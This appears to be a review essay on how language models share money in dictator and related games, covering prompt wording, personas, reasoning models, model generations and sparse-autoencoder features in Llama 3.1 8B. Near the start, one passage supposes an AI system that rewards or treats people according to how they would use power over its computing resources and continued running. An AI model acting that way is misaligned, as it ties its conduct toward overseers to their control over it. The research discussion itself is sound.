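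The recipient cannot retaliate within a single round, but the tournament still rewards reciprocity because every strategy also gets a turn as dictator. Glass notes that the results also hold for a single randomly chosen round, as long as a strategy could end up in either role. If one side were always the dictator, its score would be 37.0 minus 0.68 for each time it shared, so a self-interested player would do best by always taking. The case for sharing also depends on the dictator valuing each extra unit less than the last and being able to read the other side's strategy accurately.

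Claude was interpreting strategies it had been given, so the experiment does not show that language models themselves share conditionally, and Claude's answers are weak evidence of what it would do with its own money. Claude did have some freedom in one kind of case, when two copies of Mirror meet. Each copy shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the instructions, and Claude chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions across the tournament.

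Still, a model could learn a principle like Mirror's and apply it to people who will never hold power over it. It would get nothing back for its gifts, but they would depend on what it believed each person would have done. Glass connects this to how people treat AI systems now, while they decide how much computing power the systems get and whether the systems keep running. A system that shared on Mirror's terms might treat people according to how it thought they would use that power.

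Comparing dictator gifts with ultimatum offers cannot show whether a model's generosity depends on its partner being fair. A model that gives half because it treats its partner as fair would do so in both games, like a model that gives half to everyone. To distinguish them, a researcher could tell the model how the recipient had previously divided money with a stranger, and make clear that the model and the recipient will never meet again. A conditional giver would give less to a recipient who had kept all the money than to one who had split it, while an unconditional giver would give both the same amount. Conditional giving would not be very surprising, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has already given nothing to a recipient because of how that person reasoned about probabilities.

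## How wording, role and persona change the amount given

Mistral Small 3.1, a model with freely downloadable weights, gives away about 44% of the money when it plays the dictator but recommends giving about 1% when it advises the dictator. The payoffs are the same in both cases. People also give different amounts when researchers present the same game differently. Large changes like this could mean that models have no stable tendency to give, but that depends on what changed between the prompts.

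### Three versions of one game

The Mistral figures come from *What Do LLMs Want?*, a 2026 US Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues. They tested ten downloadable models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and AllenAI, and described the dictator game in three ways.

In the adviser version, Player A and Player B must divide a pot of money, and the model helps Player A decide what share to offer. In the player version, the description is the same, but the model is Player A. In the user version, the model divides the pot with the user. Each model gave about 120 answers across the three versions. The table shows the estimated share given when the model did not have to explain its choice.

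| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Sharing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
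| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Gemma 3 consistently gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick gave almost nothing unless the user was the recipient. Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommended giving very little as advisers but gave about half as players. The size of the pot did not meaningfully change any model's giving.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the role a model takes on strongly influences its choice. But the adviser prompt, unlike the others, also ended with a reminder that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible. A model that follows instructions should then recommend giving zero, whatever it would do as Player A, so the near-zero advice may only reflect the reminder. Adding the reminder to the player prompt, or removing it from the adviser prompt, would show whether the role or the stated goal made the difference. The advice from OLMo 2 and Phi 4 is harder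 to explain, since both recommended giving away more than half despite the reminder.

In the user version, the recipient is the user instead of Player B. Maverick and Phi 4 were most generous to the user, as one might expect of models trained to give answers that users like. But both Mistral Small models and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 gave the user less than they gave Player B.

### A recipient who can "reject"

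In all three versions, the recipient can accept or reject the offer, unlike in a standard dictator game, but Player A keeps the whole pot after a rejection. Rejecting an offer hurts only the recipient, and a selfish Player A would welcome it. Player A therefore has the same incentives as in a dictator game, even though the wording resembles an ultimatum game.

Some of the models' explanations don't seem to account for the difference. Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly by stating that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma explained a minimal offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Neither point matters in this game, because Player A loses nothing if the offer is rejected. Mistral Small 3.1 correctly stated that it would keep everything after a rejection, but then justified offering 45% partly on the grounds that this gave both sides a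 reason to accept.

If Phi 4's explanation reflects how it chose, it gave 40% strategically, in response to a threat that did not exist. In the results, such giving looks the same as generosity. Removing the option to reject would show whether the gifts depend on that option.

Cook and colleagues also ran a check called the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot into two shares and Player B picks one. Since Player B can take the larger share, a selfish Player A should make them equal. All eight models tested in this game offered roughly half, but a model that always splits equally would do that too. The check is more informative for models that gave little in the dictator game, because the difference shows that they responded to whether the other player had any power. Gemma offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game. As advisers, the Mistral Small models went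 from more than half in the pie game to 6% or less in the dictator game.

Araujo and Uhlig's results for Gemma 3 fit this pattern. The model offered 23% on average in their ultimatum games, where a refusal would have cost it money. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but Gemma's giving looks mostly strategic.

### Measuring dislike of inequality

To describe the models' choices with a few numbers, Cook and colleagues adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. If the pot is worth 1 and Player A gives a share *p*, the value of the outcome to Player A is

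*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *a* max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *b* max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the money Player A keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up with more than Player B, and *a* sets its size. The third is a penalty for ending up with less, and *b* sets its size. Only one penalty can apply at a time, and neither applies to an equal split.

If Player A is giving less than half, giving one more cent costs Player A a cent but narrows the gap between the players by two cents, which is worth 2*a* cents to Player A. The extra cent is worth giving if 2*a* is greater than 1. The same is true of every cent up to an equal split, so the best gift is zero if *a* is below 0.5 and half if *a* is above 0.5. (At exactly 0.5, every gift from zero to half is equally good.) Giving more than half costs money and also puts Player A behind, so it is never best as long as *b* is not negative.

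Real choices vary more than this, so the researchers added random noise and estimated its size along with *a* and *b*. They report the estimates as natural logarithms. Converted back, *a* is 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the eight other models with estimates. Gemma has no estimate because its offers never varied.

The usual human figures are lower. In a meta-analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) found an average of 0.290 for dislike of being ahead (*a*) and 0.426 for dislike of being behind (*b*). A later version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, reports 0.331 and 0.467.

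Cook and colleagues seem to have compared *a* with the wrong human benchmark. Fehr and Schmidt used alpha for dislike of being behind and beta for dislike of being ahead, but *What Do LLMs Want?* swaps them. Its human benchmark for alpha converts to 0.42, almost exactly Nunnari and Pozzi's figure for dislike of being behind. The right benchmark for *a* is about 0.3. Correcting this widens the gap between models and people, so it does not undermine the conclusion that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

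A bigger problem is that the dictator game cannot show how large *a* is. In the formula, the value of a gift changes at one constant rate below half and at another above half. The choices reveal only the ratio of each rate to the noise, which gives two numbers for working out three unknowns (*a*, *b* and the noise). For Phi 4, the published estimates convert to an *a* of 1.48, a *b* of 1.82 and noise of 0.31, but halving the noise and setting *a* to 0.99 and *b* to 0.66 predicts exactly the same choices. The data can show that *a* is above 0.5, and therefore above the human average, but not that it is three or five times that average.

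The formula also has no term for wording. Without noise, fitting Mistral Small 3.1's choices would require an *a* below 0.5 when it is an adviser and above 0.5 when it is a player, a difference that is lost when each model gets a single estimate. Cook and colleagues consider the models' preferences consistent mainly because the size of the pot did not matter, which is a much weaker kind of consistency than having the same preferences in both roles.

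Nunnari and Pozzi also found large differences between individuals, so an average of about 0.3 can include many people above 0.5 who give half and many below it who give nothing. Giving half and giving nothing are the two most common choices in Engel's data, although the formula explains the gifts in between only if noise is added.

### The same payoffs as a currency exchange

Language models are trained on a lot of text about dictator games and may repeat what they learned from it. To reduce this problem, Cook and colleagues kept the payoffs but changed the story, a method they call prompt masking.

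In one masked version of the dictator game, the user has returned from Japan with yen that a currency exchange would buy at full value. An acquaintance moving to Japan wants to buy the yen, and the user can offer a discount of *p*. If the acquaintance accepts, the user receives 1 − *p* of the full value. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen for the full value at no extra cost. The discount is equivalent to the gift in the original game.

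Because the user asks what discount to offer, the model is acting as an adviser. The fairest comparison is therefore with the adviser version of the original game:

| Model | Original game, as adviser | Currency exchange |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |

Three of the five models gave less in the masked version, even though it did not tell them to maximize anyone's points. OLMo 2's figure fell further, to about 17%, when it had to explain its answer. Phi 4 barely changed and still recommended selling the yen at about half price. Both Llama 4 models recommended no discount. Scout had given 45% as a player but had already recommended only 1% as an adviser, so the change of role could account for almost all of its drop.

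Cook and colleagues think masking works at least partly because it makes models rely less on what they know about research on these games. If so, models are recalling that research when they make some of their equal splits in ordinary dictator games. But the story also changes what seems fair. A person who would split a windfall with a stranger may see no reason to sell currency below the market rate. The study did not give the masked prompts to people, so it cannot show whether the models reacted more strongly than people would.

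Changing the buyer from an acquaintance to the user's best friend made no significant difference for any of the five models. Most people would probably offer a best friend a better deal, so this is evidence against the idea that the models were following ordinary social expectations.

Masking does not always reduce giving. In two versions about a landlord who could lower a tenant's rent, Gemma answered with reductions of about 12% to 13%, though it gave nothing in the original game. But in one of them, Gemma had to predict the landlord's offer, so its answer may not be what it would choose itself.

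### Telling the model who it is

A persona can change the amount given even when the game's description doesn't change. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave GPT-3.5 fifteen role prompts in five groups, then had it choose how much to give a partner who had to accept the decision. The altruistic roles included a selfless philanthropist and a compassionate social worker, and the competitive ones included a ruthless equities trader. In the control group, the model was a helpful assistant, a participant in a psychology experiment, or had no role.

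| Type of role | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% |
| Cooperative | 38% |
| Control | 18% |
| Selfish | 5% |
| Competitive | 3% |

Most gifts were nothing or half. Players assigned altruistic roles did not give significantly more than those assigned cooperative ones, and the typical gift was half in both groups. The instructions also stated that the goal was to earn money for yourself, which may explain why the control group gave so little. Brookins and DeBacker found GPT-3.5 much more inclined to share equally.

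These personas nearly determine the answer, since a selfless philanthropist who keeps all the money would be out of character. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 could make choices that fit a described motive. It played generous and selfish characters about equally well, so its choices in either kind of role don't show what it would do without one.

Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, tested persona and game details that do not name a motive. Each persona had a random combination of traits such as age, sex, education, income and Myers-Briggs personality type. Ma also varied the stake and the relationship between the players. Ten models each played 10,000 games, and Ma ran an additional check with a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Ma then compared the direction of each effect with earlier research on people.

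The models did not consistently follow human patterns. Human research gave an expected direction for 12 factors, and Llama 3.1 405B matched it on 10 of them, while GPT-4o matched it on only two. The same trait could have different effects in models of different sizes from the same family. Most models' gifts clustered at zero and at half the stake.

Ma counted only games in which the model calculated the resulting payoffs correctly. This kept 96% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, so the counted answers may not represent how the weakest models usually play.

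None of the persona's personal traits had a significant effect on how much GPT-4o gave. This counted as a failure to match people and contributed to the model's low score, but it is arguably a good sign for someone looking for a stable disposition, because the amount a recipient gets should not depend on whether the prompt describes the giver as married.

The relationship between the players had more consistent effects. Seven of the 11 models gave significantly more to a friend than to a stranger they would never meet again, and nine gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game. Chan and colleagues had found no significant effect from a future meeting in their stories. Some of the extra giving in Ma's games may be strategic, so gifts to the stranger the models would never meet again are better evidence of generosity toward partners who cannot reciprocate.

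Eight models also gave less when they could take money from the recipient, and people respond in the same direction. Ma calls this a change of framing, but it adds choices that the ordinary game does not have, so it is a different kind of change from rewording the same options.

Cook and colleagues also tried personas, using 60 fictional Americans with detailed biographies. Persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma's gifts, but less than 6% for each of the other six models. Gemma gave the user nothing when it had no persona, but often gave something when it had one. The others still mostly preferred equal splits and sometimes justified them in character. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, justified offering 45% by citing its role as an accountant who valued fairness and balance.

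### Whose money the model divides

In the adviser version, OLMo 2 recommends giving away 53% of the client's money, which is not generosity at its own expense and goes against what the client asked for. In the user version, the model gives up its own money within the story, but the recipient is the person whose approval it has learned to seek. The player version comes closest to a gift to someone powerless, at least if the model understands that a rejection cannot hurt it.

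*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports an experiment in which 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it would be to give another person each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. One group rated decisions made by a person, and the other rated decisions that the person had handed to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the results measure what people believe others approve of.

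People rated the equal split most appropriate in both groups. However, they rated eight of the 11 possible splits less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that favored the model's user. The rating for giving £4 was 0.21 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was smaller for generous splits and not significant for gifts of £8 or more.

The rating for the equal split fell by 0.20, almost as much as the rating for giving £4, so people may dislike leaving such a decision to a model, whatever amount it chooses. Ratings for generous gifts fell less, which suggests that people also object to a machine taking more for its user. A model trained on human approval would have reason to split even someone else's money equally, regardless of its own interests. An equal split conflicts with a user's request for the highest payoff, and Mistral Small and OLMo 2 resolved that conflict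 in opposite ways.

### Is there a disposition behind the changes?

Several of these models don't have a disposition to give, if such a disposition must produce similar amounts across wordings, settings and stakes. Mistral Small 3.1 gave from 1% to 44% in the original game. OLMo 2 varied much less, giving 51% to 54%, but gave only 39% with the currency exchange. Long system prompts from commercial chatbots also changed how much some models gave in Einwiller and colleagues' tests.

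But many people would also fail to meet this standard. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) combined 114 estimates from 33 studies in which people divided losses instead of gains, and found that dictators treated recipients significantly better when dividing losses. A review by Fehr and Charness (2024) found that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, but how they want to divide money depends on merit, luck and equality of opportunity. Someone who shares a lottery prize equally but keeps most of their wages may be applying the same principle both times.

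*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes earlier work by Krupka and Weber, who found that people behave differently when their view of what is appropriate changes, while their willingness to follow the norm stays the same. A model could likewise have a stable tendency to do what seems appropriate and still give half in one setting and nothing in another.

Norm-following is a plausible explanation for some of the results, since people also tend to give more to friends and less in a commercial sale. It does not explain why Gemini gave much more when the unit was "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", or why a best friend got no better price than an acquaintance. I think the evidence suggests that many models tend loosely toward equal splits, but that the amount they give also depends a good deal on details that should not matter.

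Researchers could test the norm explanation by asking a model, for each wording, which split most people would consider appropriate and, in a separate conversation, how much it would give. If the gifts rose and fell with its answers about the appropriate split, the model would be following a consistent rule even though the amounts varied. If the gifts changed while those answers stayed the same, the wording itself would be causing the change.

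A model that follows a consistent rule might still give a powerless recipient very little. Phi 4 Reasoning gave 44% when the prompt described two players dividing a pot, but recommended a discount of 16% when the prompt described a sale. An AI system that manages purchases or budgets will mostly face decisions that resemble the sale.

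## Whether more capable models give more or less

Whether more capable models give more depends on whether "more capable" means understanding the game better, reasoning longer before answering, or belonging to a newer generation. Early models that didn't understand their payoffs gave almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about their generosity. Reasoning models usually give less than similar models that answer right away, although the size of the drop depends on the prompt. Newer generations don't consistently give more or less than older ones.

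### Checking that a model understands its payoffs

In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich ran an early dictator game experiment on several of OpenAI's language models. Each model also did a control task in which it chose its own payoff from a range, with no other player involved. A model that understands this task and prefers a larger payoff should choose the highest amount. Only text-davinci-003, the most advanced model in the study, did so in most trials (92%).

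The same model was also the most generous, with a median gift of about 32% to 36% to another AI model and 22% to the human experimenter. The weaker models gave about 1% or less. On these figures alone, generosity seems to increase with capability.

The control task undermines that reading. A selfish player would take the highest payoff when nobody else is involved, but the weaker models usually did not. A model that tends to write a small number whenever a prompt offers a range would take very little for itself in the control task and give very little in the dictator game, and neither choice would reflect a motive. The weaker models' small gifts are therefore better evidence of failure at the task than of selfishness. Only one model's gifts are informative, which is not enough to show a trend.

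Text-davinci-003's gifts are easier to interpret because it passed the control task. It usually took the maximum when it was alone but gave up a substantial share when there was a recipient, so it wasn't just choosing the largest number for itself. It may still have been following a norm of sharing, and it gave the human less than it gave other AIs. Four of the six newer models that Araujo and Uhlig tested offered humans more than they offered other AIs, but those humans could refuse.

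Johnson and Obradovich tried to make the stakes real by paying in tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for the use of its models. But tokens may be worth nothing to the model itself. They let the model process more text, and it's unclear why that would be good for it. If it isn't, the model loses nothing by giving the tokens away.

The researchers' wording became more cautious. An early version of the paper reported "behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an AI agent". The title of the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 refers to completions (the text a model produces to continue a prompt) that "simulate altruism". The later wording fits the evidence better, since the experiment measured what the models wrote.

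### Reasoning before answering

Current models rarely have trouble with rules this simple, although some small ones, such as Qwen 2.5 7B in Ma's study, still miscalculate the payoffs. Researchers can test whether models that do understand the game change how much they give when they think about it for longer.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points, its partner had none, and the model decided how many to give. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model, with one wording.

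They also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players start with 100 points each and decide at the same time whether to keep their points or give them all to the other player, who receives double the amount. If both give, each ends up with 200 points, and if both keep, each has 100. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other has 300. A player earns 100 points more by keeping than by giving, whatever the partner does.

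| Direct answer → with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% |

All four reasoning models gave significantly less as dictators. But they still gave at least roughly the human average of 28%, so "calculated greed" seems too strong a description of these gifts.

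Giving also declined in different ways in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which the averages don't show. o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials, and its average and spread are almost exactly what they would be if it had split equally in the rest. So o1 usually behaved like GPT-4o, but sometimes kept everything. DeepSeek-R1 reliably gave about a quarter. Its gifts varied so little that it could have given nothing in at most two of its 100 trials. R1's average fell by much more than o1's, but a recipient was far more likely to get nothing from o1.

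These gifts may not measure generosity alone. The prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so a model might have given something in case it met the partner again. In a cleaner test, the prompt would state that the players will never meet again.

### Why cooperation fell further than giving

As dictator, o1 gave away 42% on average, but it cooperated in only 16% of prisoner's dilemmas. If reasoning had simply made the models selfish, their dictator gifts should have fallen sharply too, because it is even easier to see in the dictator game that keeping everything pays best.

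A dislike of inequality could produce both results. A dictator can guarantee an equal outcome by giving half. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving leads to an equal outcome only if the partner gives too. Otherwise the giver ends up with nothing and the partner with 300. Under the formula that Cook and colleagues adapted from Fehr and Schmidt, a player with *a* (dislike of being ahead) at 0.6 and *b* (dislike of being behind) at 0.5 always gives half as dictator. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same player gives only if it estimates at least a 76% chance that its partner will. Reasoning could therefore reduce cooperation by lowering a model's estimate of that chance, even if its dislike of inequality stayed the same.

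A model can give generously as dictator and still rarely cooperate. DeepSeek-V3 gave 49% as dictator but cooperated in only three of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, which left almost no room for cooperation to fall between the two models in its pair. The size of the drop in one game also doesn't predict the size of the drop in the other. Dictator gifts fell by about 8 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by about 9 points when Claude used extended thinking, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 79 points and 4 points, respectively. A large drop in cooperation is therefore poor evidence of how a model would treat a partner who cannot respond.

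### Is reasoning itself the cause?

Paired models can differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December 2024, and Li and Shirado had to assume that paired models shared much of their training. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it uses the same model with extended thinking turned on or off.

Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o, but in a public goods game. Four players each keep 100 points or contribute them to a group project, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of the 100 points, but the group gains 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote 15 reasoning steps. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".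 The content of such a step could lower contributions regardless of the length of the reasoning.

Models that contributed less also earned less as a group. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by keeping its points while they contributed.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback encourages the generous first response, and that reasoning techniques introduce a competitive outlook. They trace some of those techniques to programs built to beat professional poker players, where one player's gain is another's loss. The poker explanation is speculative and doesn't account for Claude's continued cooperation. A simpler possibility is that a model that reasons at length treats the game as a problem whose correct answer is to earn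 the most points.

### The same comparison with other prompts

Results from other dictator games are less consistent. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in almost every trial, compared with about 28% in Li and Shirado's. Polachek and colleagues told R1 in the prompt that the lowest offer would earn the most money, which may have encouraged it to treat earning money as the task.

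Cook and colleagues also tested both Phi 4 and Phi 4 Reasoning, which Microsoft made by training Phi 4 further. The two models gave almost the same share when they played as Player A. Phi 4 Reasoning gave about 20 percentage points less than Phi 4 when it advised Player A or shared with the user, and 37 points less in the currency exchange story.

The adviser prompt's reminder to maximize points may explain part of this, since a reasoning model may follow such an instruction more closely. It can't explain all of it, because the other two prompts had no such reminder. Perhaps the reasoning version is more sensitive to context, and working through the decision makes a half-price sale hard to justify.

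Reasoning also does not seem to make a model ignore the wording and respond only to the payoffs. Dong and colleagues measured how much a change of wording mattered from 0 to 1, where 0 means it made no difference to how well they could predict a model's choices. Across the four main models, the average score was 0.53 in the dictator game, compared with 0.05 for choices between lotteries.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average score across seven games by about 13%. In the dictator game, it increased the score by about 2%, and by 31% for Gemma 3 12B. Dong and colleagues found that in their written reasoning, models discussed expected values and strategy in some games, and fairness and cooperation, which depend more on the story, in others. DeepSeek-R1 was much more consistent than most of the other models in three games, not including the dictator game.

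### Reasoning models and sadness

Reasoning can also change how strongly a model reacts to an emotion. People tend to give more when they are sad, and *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The models played a one-shot dictator game, worded several ways, in which they divided a sum of $5 to $15 by choosing from a list of whole-dollar amounts.

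The researchers induced sadness either with a prompt that gave the model a sad persona or story, or by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to shift its output. Both methods made the reasoning models give more than they did in a neutral state. Models that answered directly reacted less strongly and less consistently, and the direction varied.

Prompting and steering seem to work differently. After a sad prompt, the models reasoned calmly about how a sad person should act. They may have been applying what they had learned about psychology, much as a model can recall research on dictator games. Steering gave the reasoning an emotional tone. In several gambling tasks, Tak and colleagues steered only the reasoning, not the final answer, and the effects were broadly similar to steering both. Much of steering's influence therefore seems to pass through the reasoning,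 which could explain why models that reason react more consistently.

These results concern changes from a neutral state, so they don't show whether reasoning raised or lowered the usual gift. The reasoning models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns during training). Still, the results show that longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make generosity more stable, since sadness affected the reasoning models' giving most reliably even though it didn't change the payoffs.

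The same study gives some evidence that reasoning models look for the answer that pays most. When the prompt set no goal, they tended to choose between gambles by expected value, which is the payoff multiplied by its probability. They followed their financial interest less closely when trading. Qwen3-4B's lowest selling price for household items averaged $5.17, while the most it would pay for them averaged $7.89. People usually ask for more than they would pay. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to name fair prices instead of prices that benefit them. If so, a model that calculates carefully can still have habits that lose it money.

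### Newer generations

In Polachek and colleagues' dictator game, every model received the same prompts, so generations can be compared directly. Among OpenAI's models, the share given rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, then fell to about a third with GPT-5.1. Among Google's, it rose from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the game used only one wording, some of these differences may come from how each generation interpreted it.

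Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's smaller models, from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 6% for GPT-5 mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. It rose at Google, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

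Some of the differences are smaller than they appear. OpenAI's decline is about eightfold between the two mini models. Affonso's 33-fold figure compares GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o mini.

The models also faced different opponents. The cheaper models played both each other and simple programs with fixed strategies, while most of the leading models played only the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had not. When a model responds like this, its cooperation rate depends heavily on whom it plays, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between Anthropic's cheaper models (about 40%) and its leading models (about 70%) reflects capability.

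The final round of a repeated game is more relevant to powerless partners, because the partner can no longer respond. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Both were leading models and knew how many rounds there would be, so the difference between them is not explained by only one being capable enough to work out that its partner could no longer retaliate.

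Affonso interprets Claude's behavior as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake. But Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated right after its partner had failed to, so much of its last-round cooperation may have reciprocated the partner's cooperation in the ninth round. Such reciprocity would still benefit a partner that can no longer retaliate, but only one that had already cooperated, which the recipient in a dictator game has had no chance to do.

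Behavior can also reverse between models that the same company releases months apart. In a game studied in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), two players alternately choose to take, which ends the game, or to pass. When passing to the end led to an equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third decision onward. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have been correcting sycophancy, the tendency to please users too readily. That is a guess, but if some of a model's generosity comes from an eagerness to please, correcting sycophancy could also make the model less generous.

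### From a few comparisons to a trend

The best evidence for any trend is that dictator gifts fell with reasoning in all four of Li and Shirado's pairs. With 100 trials per model, each drop is clear for that prompt, but there are still only four pairs. If reasoning were equally likely to raise or lower giving in a randomly chosen pair, gifts would fall in all four one time in 16. Phi 4's gift as a player also barely changed, so the drop isn't universal.

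The models in those four pairs are all old now. The 2026 studies of leading models either compared different models with each other or measured cooperation. The studies that compared similar models with and without reasoning used small models. In an early version of the study of personas and dictator games, Ma (2024) concluded that differences between model designs and prompts followed no clear pattern. The newer results give little reason to revise that conclusion.

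A better test would take one current model and vary only how long it reasons, using many wordings of a dictator game between players who will never meet again. It would include Johnson and Obradovich's control task and report both the average amount given and how often the model gives nothing. Repeating the test on each new release would separate the effect of longer reasoning from other changes in training. Even a clear decline in giving might not continue, because developers could train a model that reasons at length to give more.

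## Internal features that raise or lower giving

A model's answers alone don't show whether one tendency produces its gifts in different games or each prompt triggers a separate habit. When a model's weights are freely available, researchers can look for such a tendency in its internal activity and change that activity directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, one such change raised or lowered giving in several games. But it may not act on generosity, because it also made the model require a larger share before accepting an offer.

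### Splitting activity into features

A language model processes each token in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, the model's internal activity for that token is a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because a concept such as money is usually spread over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed pattern across the 4,096 numbers, multiplied by a strength:

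*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the model's activity, each *d* is a feature's pattern, and each *f* is that feature's current strength, which is zero or more. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment, so the network learns patterns that let it rebuild *h* from a few features at a time. For example, when the model reads about two people dividing $100, features for money and for pairs of people might be active, while features for cooking and French grammar stay at zero.

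Researchers don't specify which features the network learns, so they have to work out afterward what each one responds to. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that the features are not guaranteed to be a complete list, so researchers may also miss something.

### From two characters to 2,048 features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features that affect how much Llama gives in the dictator game. In their neutral prompt, they told the model it was a decision maker paired with another player and asked it to divide $100 by answering with a single whole number. In two other prompts, they added one word to make it a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker.

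The average gift was 46.4% with the neutral prompt, 49.1% with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish". The researchers calculated these averages from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens instead of sampling many answers. Most of the 27-point difference between the two characters comes from "selfish", which lowered giving by 24.3 points from the neutral level, while "generous" raised it by only 2.7.

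Zhang and colleagues then recorded the model's activity at the end of each prompt and subtracted the activity for the selfish version from that for the generous one. They scored every feature by how closely its pattern matched this difference. To exclude features that depended on one wording, they repeated the process with eight variations, which changed the sum of money or used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept features that scored highly and pointed the same way in all nine comparisons, then selected the top 2,048 out of about 8.4 million. Most of these were in the middle layers.

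Next, Zhang and colleagues checked which other tasks activated the selected features, using 30 questions from each of six benchmarks. Three benchmarks require several steps of reasoning, as in math problems, and three require quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. They ranked the features by how much more the multi-step tasks activated them than the quicker ones did, and labeled the top third "System 2" (328 features) and the bottom third "System 1" (327 features). The names come from psychology's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking, but the researchers don't claim that the model has two such systems.

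The researchers also looked at the ten tokens that each feature made most likely. They classified a feature as fairness-related if these tokens included a word such as "split" or "equal", and as self-interested if they included a word such as "zero" or "minimal". About two-thirds of the features in these two groups were self-interested. The fairness features mostly belonged to the System 2 group.

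Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may be linked to deliberation, as in theories that people need self-control to override selfish impulses. That seems at odds with the finding that models usually give less when they reason for longer. A simpler explanation may be that fairness and arithmetic share vocabulary. One of the math problems describes a robe that needs half as much white fiber as blue, and a feature for "half" could be active there even though the problem doesn't involve fairness. Llama also had to answer the dictator game with only a number, so it could not deliberate in writing.

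### Swapping the features

A feature could accompany generous answers without influencing them. To test for influence, the researchers gave the model the prompt that described it as generous, but replaced the strengths of selected features with the values they had recorded under the selfish prompt.

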